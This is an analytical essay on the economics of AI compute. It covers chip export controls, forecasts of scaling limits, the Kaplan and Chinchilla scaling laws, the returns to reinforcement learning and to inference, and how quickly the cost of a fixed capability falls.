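China can get some compute by smuggling chips and making its own. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, but Epoch AI estimates that the site has just 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with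 72% in the United States.

The controls can make compute cheaper for everyone else. Parekh reports SemiAnalysis's view that the November rule will send chips from South-East Asia to the United States, where they will add to supply in 2027. The rule would then raise the cost of compute for Moonshot and lower it for its American competitors.

### Forecasts of physical limits

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, examined how electricity, chip production, training data and signal delays between chips could limit the size of training runs. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chip production were the tightest limits.

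Growth has kept up with that forecast so far. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the compute used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, slightly faster than the fourfold growth the study projected. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 2030 figure is 400 times larger, and developers would reach it in late 2029 if compute grew fourfold a year.

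The study also expected that a single data-centre campus might draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. By mid-2026 a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already had about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing capacity of 700,000 H100s. If all of it worked on one model for 100 days, at an assumed 40% of peak speed, the run would come to:

700,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP

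This is about five times the size of Grok 4's run. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need a site 83 times as powerful, more time, or several sites working together. If the capacity of the largest single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach that level in early 2030.

Chip production could still make the forecast hard to meet. If the largest training run keeps growing fourfold a year while the total computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of each year's new compute must grow more than sixfold in four years. The share has some room to grow, since Broadcom's TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026 had nearly three times the computing power of the New Carlisle site. But a developer cannot use those chips to train a model and serve paying customers at the same time.

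## How much capability does more training compute buy?

A developer that moves chips from serving customers to training gives up revenue now for a better model later. To decide whether that is worthwhile, it has to predict how much better the model will be. Developers predict this with scaling laws, formulas they fit to the losses of many small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

### The first scaling laws

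Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor always lowered the loss by the same percentage. With C for training compute and C₀ for a constant:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

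Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Design details mattered much less than scale. Varying the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

The same paper gives the usual rule for the cost of training. On top of the two FLOP per parameter that running a model takes for each token, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

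training compute = 6 × N × D

A laboratory with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into model size, so a laboratory with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), Chinchilla used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, but Chinchilla performed better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes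 the earlier mistake to extrapolating from the first part of training runs, which favours large models that stop training early. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the new balance between size and data was worth as much as 1.75 times the compute for small models and four times for the largest of that period.

### Why size and data have to grow together

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss as a sum of three terms:

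loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because some of what people write is unpredictable, such as the name a novelist chooses for a character. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Together they make up the reducible loss. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as parameters and text increase.

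The original constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio DeepMind had used. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the error arose because the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer.

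| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Corrected | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

At a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. The size term then falls by α percent and the data term rises by β percent. The best balance is the point where the two changes cancel:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

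Substituting D = C / 6N gives the best size for any budget, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra. N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Because α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to a half, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times the parameters and three times the text. Both terms then shrink at the same rate:

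reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

In the original fit this exponent is −0.155. Ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. In the corrected fit the exponent is −0.178, so ten times the compute removes 34% and halving takes about 49 times. The corrected fit gives these losses for a well-balanced model:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
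|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 0.157 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.104 | 1.921 | 14.6% |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.069 | 1.886 | 15.2% |
| 5.9 × 10^26 (about the size of Grok 4's run) | 0.046 | 1.863 | 15.5% |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it and lowers the loss by two thirds as much as the previous step did, so the improvement per FLOP falls about fifteenfold with each step. Returns diminish even faster if only the model or only the training text grows. If DeepMind had made Chinchilla infinitely large without adding any text, the reducible loss would have stopped at about 0.076, slightly above what scaling both together would reach with 100 times the compute.

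The lower rows are extrapolations, since the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local descriptions whose slope can differ from one range to another. The amount of loss left to remove is also uncertain, because the two estimates of the loss floor, E, differ by 0.12, which is most of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

Developers also depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects many customers may train a smaller model on far more text, which takes more training compute to reach the same loss but makes each request cheaper to serve.

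### From lower loss to useful ability

In the table, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the typical probability of the right token by less than two percentage points. But the loss averages over every token, and most tokens have little effect on whether an answer is right. If a model writes a plus sign instead of a minus in a long calculation, its answer will be wrong, even though one bad prediction among hundreds hardly changes the average.

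Smooth progress in loss can produce sudden gains on particular tasks, for example those that require many correct steps in a row. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task in about one attempt out of 200. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. Someone who tested only the finished task would see a success rate near zero, then a jump. Real models can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the jump may be less steep.

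The choice of test can also create a threshold below which more training compute doesn't raise the score. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored no better than guessing, and some did worse because they couldn't follow the format of the questions.

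People have been much better at forecasting loss than at forecasting which abilities will come with it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

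Overall capability is easier to predict than single abilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of 19 open-weight models from their loss after pretraining and their release dates. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation. The choice of text for measuring loss (code, web pages or a mixture of other texts) made little difference. But at the same pretraining loss, models scored 6.9 points higher for each year later they were released, so much of what developers have learned to do after pretraining does not show up in the loss.

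### Benchmark gains from ten times the compute

Denain's estimates are the most direct available. Above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a score about 12 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond and about 17 points higher on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, though the MATH results are more scattered. The estimates come from comparing models of different ages, and newer models tend to do better. If the newer models also used more compute, the estimates overstate the effect of compute, because some of the improvement came from better methods.

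Model families offer a cleaner comparison, because a developer trains all the members in much the same way. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, so compute differed only with size. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 98 and the 70-billion-parameter model 114, a gain of 15 points before rounding for ten times the compute. The return was smaller for Llama 3.1, whose 8-billion-parameter model scores 115 and 405-billion-parameter model 129, or about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

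The range of 8 to 15 points is rough because the small models' scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, and because Meta increased only the size of the models, while under the formula the amount of training text should grow too. Still, 15 points is about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o3-mini's successors in the spring of 2025, so users would notice the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute.

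### Reinforcement learning as a second use of compute

All of these formulas describe pretraining. Developers can also use training compute for reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error stage that follows. Much of that compute goes to generating the model's attempts at problems. A model may write thousands of tokens to solve one problem and get a single grade, whereas in pretraining it can learn from every token.

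RL can nevertheless add a great deal to a finished base model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and much of the gain came from RL. The gap is 18 points in Epoch AI's table, rather than 22. Some of it comes from compute spent when the model is used, because o3 is a reasoning model and works through a problem at length before it answers.

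The returns to RL follow a different curve from those to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested models on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training and fitted an S-curve to the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed:

pass rate = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL and R_max is the ceiling. C is the compute spent on RL, C_mid is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. As an illustration, take a model that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80%, and reaches the midpoint after 10,000 GPU-hours, with s equal to 1:

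| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | |
| 10,000 | 50% | 25 points |
| 100,000 | 75% | 25 points |
| 1,000,000 | 79% | 5 points |

RL is an excellent use of compute for a developer in the middle of this curve, but it becomes almost useless near the top. The ceiling depends on the particular model, method and set of problems, and a better base model can raise it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that a much larger model in the same experiments needed a sixth of the RL compute to match one with 8 billion parameters, then overtook it.

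Researchers cannot easily predict where the curve will flatten. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because most runs end before the plateau. Both also predicted mathematics scores accurately at up to about twice the compute in the data, but their errors were larger for coding and planning. Such a fit is much less useful to a laboratory planning a tenfold increase in compute than a pretraining fit would be.

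RL also cannot replace pretraining indefinitely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's performance after RL is predictable from its pretraining loss. RL gets better results from a better base model, but the diminishing returns of pretraining also affect the finished model.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each new whole-number version of GPT.

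The explanation is that RL still used little compute. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Tripling the later training therefore added little to the total, and with the new methods for reasoning models it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance to about a tenth. In its illustration, a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training.

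OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, compute and suitable training problems, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose to push RL as far as it could on a smaller model and release it sooner. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

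Scaling up RL could not stay cheap for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that RL compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and tripling RL would then cost about as much as tripling pretraining.

### Have the returns run out?

Late in 2024, news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

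GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, against 126.2 for the original GPT-4. This was the highest score of any non-reasoning model up to then, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that scale had stopped working. If the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took about ten times the compute, as OpenAI's usual naming pattern suggests, the 11-point gain is in line with the gains in the Llama families. Part of it must have come from two years of better methods, so compute alone may have contributed less. The model was disappointing mainly because RL offered larger capability gains for less money.

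Chips were also scarce. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. By the middle of 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site could have done a run of that size in about six weeks, at 40% of peak speed.

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that, in OpenAI's loss data, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) had a pretraining loss close to that of GPT-4 (March 2023). Yet GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher on the ECI, and almost all of that improvement came after pretraining, from further training and from compute at the time of use. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 and scored 21 points higher. The pretraining loss of GPT-6.2 was much lower again, after a sharp acceleration during 2026 that has several possible causes.

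*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes these data as proof that pretraining still improves models. That seems right, but Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Without it, we can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better use of each FLOP. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and was applying two years of research at once.

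Results from other developers show how much the training method matters. Grok 4's training run was the largest known in 2025, but the model scored 147 on the ECI, the same as o3, which came out three months earlier. GPT-5 passed both a month after Grok 4's release. Anthropic's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, may have caused both speedups. If so, each developer gets this boost only once, but help from coding agents could also explain Anthropic's speedup.

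### Diminishing returns and economic value

A developer can make money from another increase in training compute even when returns per FLOP are diminishing steeply. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, raising spending on a pretraining run from $200 million to $2 billion removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, and raising it again to $20 billion removes a third of what is left. Cheaper hardware helps only slowly, since if performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, it will take almost six years for a run ten times as large to cost what the smaller run costs today.

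However, customers pay for what a model can do, not for reductions in its loss. Equal gains in accuracy can differ in value. If a model goes from 50% to 62% correct on an office task, a person still has to check everything. If it goes from 86% to 98%, it makes a seventh as many mistakes, and some customers may stop checking. The second improvement could be worth many times as much as the first, even if it took ten times the compute. But once a model does a job almost perfectly, a better one adds little to that job's value.

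The number of customers matters as well, because a developer pays for training once and can then sell the better model to everyone. If the larger run costs an extra $1.8 billion and raises profit by $1 per million tokens, the developer has to sell 1.8 quadrillion tokens to recover the money. A company that sells 10 trillion tokens a day would need 180 days, and one that sells 100 billion a day would need 49 years. Even the larger company would lose money if a rival released a better model after three months and took its customers.

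## How much capability does compute buy at the time of use?

A developer can also get better results from a trained model by using more compute on each request. The model can reason for longer before it answers or attempt the same problem many times, or many copies of it can work together as agents.

### Longer reasoning

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it can't put extra work into a difficult one. But it can write out intermediate steps and use them as it continues. Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to write thousands of tokens of these steps, checking results and trying another method when one fails.

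OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, with a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. About 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from around 20% to around 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The chart's cost axis is logarithmic, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that this makes exponentially rising costs look like steady progress. If a score of 20% cost $1 per problem, 50% would cost $10 and 80% would cost $100.

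Long reasoning also makes each token more expensive, because the model has to take account of everything it has written so far. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use this approximation:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length)

The context is all the text the model is working from, and the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the second term equals the first at a context of about 53,000 tokens. Beyond that point, each token takes more than twice the compute given by the usual rule of two FLOP per parameter.

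### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one correct attempt = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, the chance grows like this:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 228 | 99% |

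If each attempt costs $1 and has a 2% chance of being correct, a user who stops at the first correct answer spends $50 on average. But to stop there, the user has to recognise that the answer is correct. Someone who makes 100 attempts and picks one at random still has only a 2% chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help either if a wrong answer turns up more often than the correct one.

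An imperfect checker limits how often accepted answers are right, and more attempts can't raise that limit. If 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct, a checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones would accept those 20 and 49 wrong answers, so only 29% of accepted answers would be right. If it accepted just 0.1% of wrong answers, 95% would be right. Improving the checker can therefore be worth far more than buying extra attempts.

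Brown and colleagues ran an early large experiment on repeated attempts, with up to 10,000 per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Each fault came with tests that a computer could run, so it was easy to pick out a working fix.

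Mathematical word problems had no such tests to identify correct answers. A small Llama 3 model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to select the correct answers by majority vote and with reward models, which are models trained to score answers. The best of these methods selected a correct answer for 40.5% of the problems with 100 attempts and for only 41.4% with 10,000.

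The simple formula is also too optimistic for a whole set of problems, because some are much harder than others. If DeepSeek had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each software fault on every attempt, five attempts per fault would have fixed 58% of them, but it fixed only 29.6%. Models cannot solve some problems at all. The Pythia family, for example, solved none of the competitive programming problems even with 10,000 attempts.

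Brown and colleagues found that another curve often fits the share of problems solved:

share solved ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here a and b are negative constants that depend on the model and the problems. A curve through DeepSeek's results for one and 250 attempts gives 27% at five attempts, fairly close to the real figure. On that curve, reaching 80% would take about 24,000 attempts.

The cost per fix shows the diminishing returns more directly. The table uses 2024 prices from the same study and assumes the developer pays for every attempt, even after one has succeeded.

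| Model | Attempts | Cost per fault | Share fixed | Cost per successful fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1 | $0.007 | 15.9% | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | $0.036 | 29.6% | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 250 | $1.80 | 56% | $3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.0% | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.7% | $0.64 |

Five attempts by the cheap model beat one attempt by either of the expensive models and cost less than a third as much. Increasing the number of attempts from five to 250 was much less cost-effective, at about $6.70 for each additional fix.

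### Larger budgets for newer models

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested more recent models for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI. They gave the models bigger token budgets than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers. These are the average gains over the usual budget for each test:

| Test | Budget in tokens | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
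|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

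The last column puts the gains on a common scale by assuming that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. This matters most for TerminalBench, where the gain of 1.3 points came from a budget increase of only 37%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used just 12 problems and the models differed widely. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra compute not helping, since using 625 times as many tokens left the score almost unchanged.

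On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25 points when a program told it whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points without that feedback. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't provide it. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a real user, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was right, whereas a user would have to choose one.

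Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at lower budgets, while most later models kept improving at higher ones. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Better training can therefore increase how much a model gains from extra inference compute, and a test with a small budget may miss much of the difference between two models.

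The best way to divide a budget depends on the task. Splitting it across several separate attempts worked best for answering questions but less well for tasks in which the model uses a computer, probably because a single long attempt can build on files and results it has already produced.

### Teams of agents and the price of a result

Agents in a team can divide up a job and share what they find, which independent attempts can't do. A team also finishes sooner than one agent doing the same amount of work. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. One agent would need about a century to work that long.

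OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to work on the problem. It gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, with some groups seeking a proof and others a disproof. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and shared the most useful ideas between groups. The agents found a proof that the equations can break down, and another model spent 17 hours putting it into a form that a computer could check.

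The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. At $50 per million tokens, the output would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with his estimate. Work on all the problems in the project took about 300 billion tokens, more than half of which went to work other than the main result. A laboratory that can't tell in advance which problem it will solve also has to pay for the unsuccessful searches.

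A biology search was much cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports an unusual pattern in viral DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude发现神秘DNA系统！狂烧2.1 亿Token挖出「上帝手术刀」*, a Chinese news report. They examined more than 200,000 enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. At $50 per million tokens, the search would have cost at most about $10,500, or $11 per agent.

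That price leaves out the scientists and the laboratory experiments that tested the finding, and nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says that researchers in Copenhagen had already made essentially the same finding and had shared their unpublished work with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations. Rodríguez Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying, but he suspects that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, $10,500 of compute would buy less discovery than the announcement implies.

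In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168.

### Trading training for inference

A developer can often reach the same score with a smaller training run and more inference, or the reverse. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that cutting training compute to a tenth requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference for the same performance.

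Because only the inference cost recurs, the better choice depends on how much people will use the model. Let T be the compute for the larger training run and I the total inference that its users would need. The smaller run saves 0.9T but adds 24I. It uses less compute overall only if:

I < 0.9T / 24 ≈ 0.04T

A popular model passes this limit quickly. For a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP of inference. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and serves 10 trillion tokens a day reaches it in nine days. For a model used this heavily, the larger training run is the better investment.

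When someone needs a result only once, paying for more inference is cheaper than paying for a larger training run. Suppose a mathematical proof costs $5 million in inference, and a training run ten times as large would cut this to $200,000. If the larger run costs an extra $1.8 billion, the developer would have to produce 375 such proofs to recover the money.

A developer can make up for a smaller training run with extra inference only up to a point. MIRI finds that performance stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training score higher at any inference budget. Extra inference is also a weaker substitute for training on long, difficult tasks, where larger models gain more from each token.

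### Did recent progress come from spending more per task?

If models have improved mainly because developers spend more on inference per task, progress could slow once an AI agent costs as much as a human worker.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, argued in December 2025 that this was starting to happen. Ord used a METR chart that shows how a model's time horizon grows with the budget for each task, and calculated:

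hourly cost = budget per task / time horizon in human hours

Every model on the chart has a point where its hourly cost is lowest, after which its horizon grows more slowly than the budget. That lowest cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the models' limits, GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. By this measure, making GPT-5's horizon 2.7 times as long took 25 times the budget. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, so Ord concluded that economically useful AI would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

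Ord called the evidence moderate and named several weaknesses. The chart covered only a few models, some of which gave no answer until the budget had almost run out. The costs of OpenAI's models, which account for much of the apparent rise, were estimated from the prices of the older o1 and may have been several times too high.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, objected that a longer task should cost more, for an AI as for a person. An agent that charges $1 for a one-hour task and $10 for a ten-hour task is no less competitive with humans on the longer one. Progress becomes unsustainable only if the AI's cost keeps rising relative to what a human would cost for the same work. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suspected that most of the progress in 2025 had not required such a rise. However,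 Greenblatt used invented data to make the case, and allowed that some advances, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably did depend on spending more relative to human cost.

A later, more detailed analysis by Redwood Research used real data from METR. It multiplied the tokens used in each attempt by the model's price per token and compared the result with the human cost of the same task. For tasks near each recent model's 50% horizon, a typical success cost about 3% as much as a human, and this share had not risen as horizons grew. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, the time horizon still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no cost limit.

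The two analyses disagree partly because Ord divided a spending limit by the time horizon. The limit has to be high enough for the most expensive tasks that affect the horizon, even though most tasks use much less. In Redwood's data, successes on four-hour tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon, so Ord's method divided the budget for a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours. GPT-5's typical success on a task of one to two hours cost $1.29, but reaching a horizon of that length on the chart took a budget of more than $10.

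Redwood's method is biased in the other direction because it mostly counts successful attempts, and models may succeed more often on cheap tasks. Including failures raised the typical cost for o1 and o3, whose failed attempts are expensive, but there was still no upward trend. If half of all attempts fail and each attempt costs 3% of the human price, a success costs about 6%, plus the cost of checking the work. Models fail at some tasks every time, so a company would also have to limit retries.

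Redwood has better evidence than Ord on whether spending per task has driven the trend, because it measured the cost of individual tasks and used more models. But Ord is right that a given model becomes expensive near the limit of its ability. Longer reasoning also contributed a great deal to the first reasoning models' gains. In an earlier comparison with an ordinary model, Ord attributed 63% of the improvement on GPQA Diamond's science questions and 92% of the improvement on a mock AIME to extra inference.

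Both findings can be true, because a model can use many more tokens than its predecessor and still cost far less than a person. If a model costs 3% as much as a person, spending per task could rise about 33-fold before their costs were equal. If developers increased that share tenfold every year, the model would cost as much as the person in 18 months, but METR's data show no such increase. Ord's figures apply only to models that were among the best available at release, and Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching the same capability usually falls quickly afterwards.

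## How fast does the same capability get cheaper?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A developer could now train a model with that score using far less compute, and a customer could pay far less to use one. The price of the best model on sale has not fallen steadily in the same way. People often quote a figure for one of these trends as if it applied to the others.

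| Trend | What stays fixed | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A loss or a test score | The least compute that has produced a model at that level |
| Price of use | A test score | The lowest price of running a model at that level |
| Price of the best model | Only its rank | What the leading model charges per token or per task |

### Compute needed to train to a fixed level

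*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the standard estimate. It compared more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold drop each year. The confidence interval for the halving time was five to fourteen months.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with two similar ones from 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and a study of AI prices found about threefold. The agreement may be partly luck, since the three figures are based on model losses, an executive's judgement and prices respectively. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider range, in which the compute needed for the same capability falls severalfold a year, possibly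 tenfold or more. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

Comparing finished models by their test scores gives much higher figures. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each score level it considers, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 per year.

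Test scores reflect improvements in reinforcement learning and reasoning, which pretraining loss does not measure. They also rise when developers tune models to the tests. A trailing company can also train its model on a stronger model's answers without counting the compute used to develop the stronger model. The catch-up rate therefore measures how soon others can reproduce a capability cheaply, and the leaders' own methods may be improving much more slowly.

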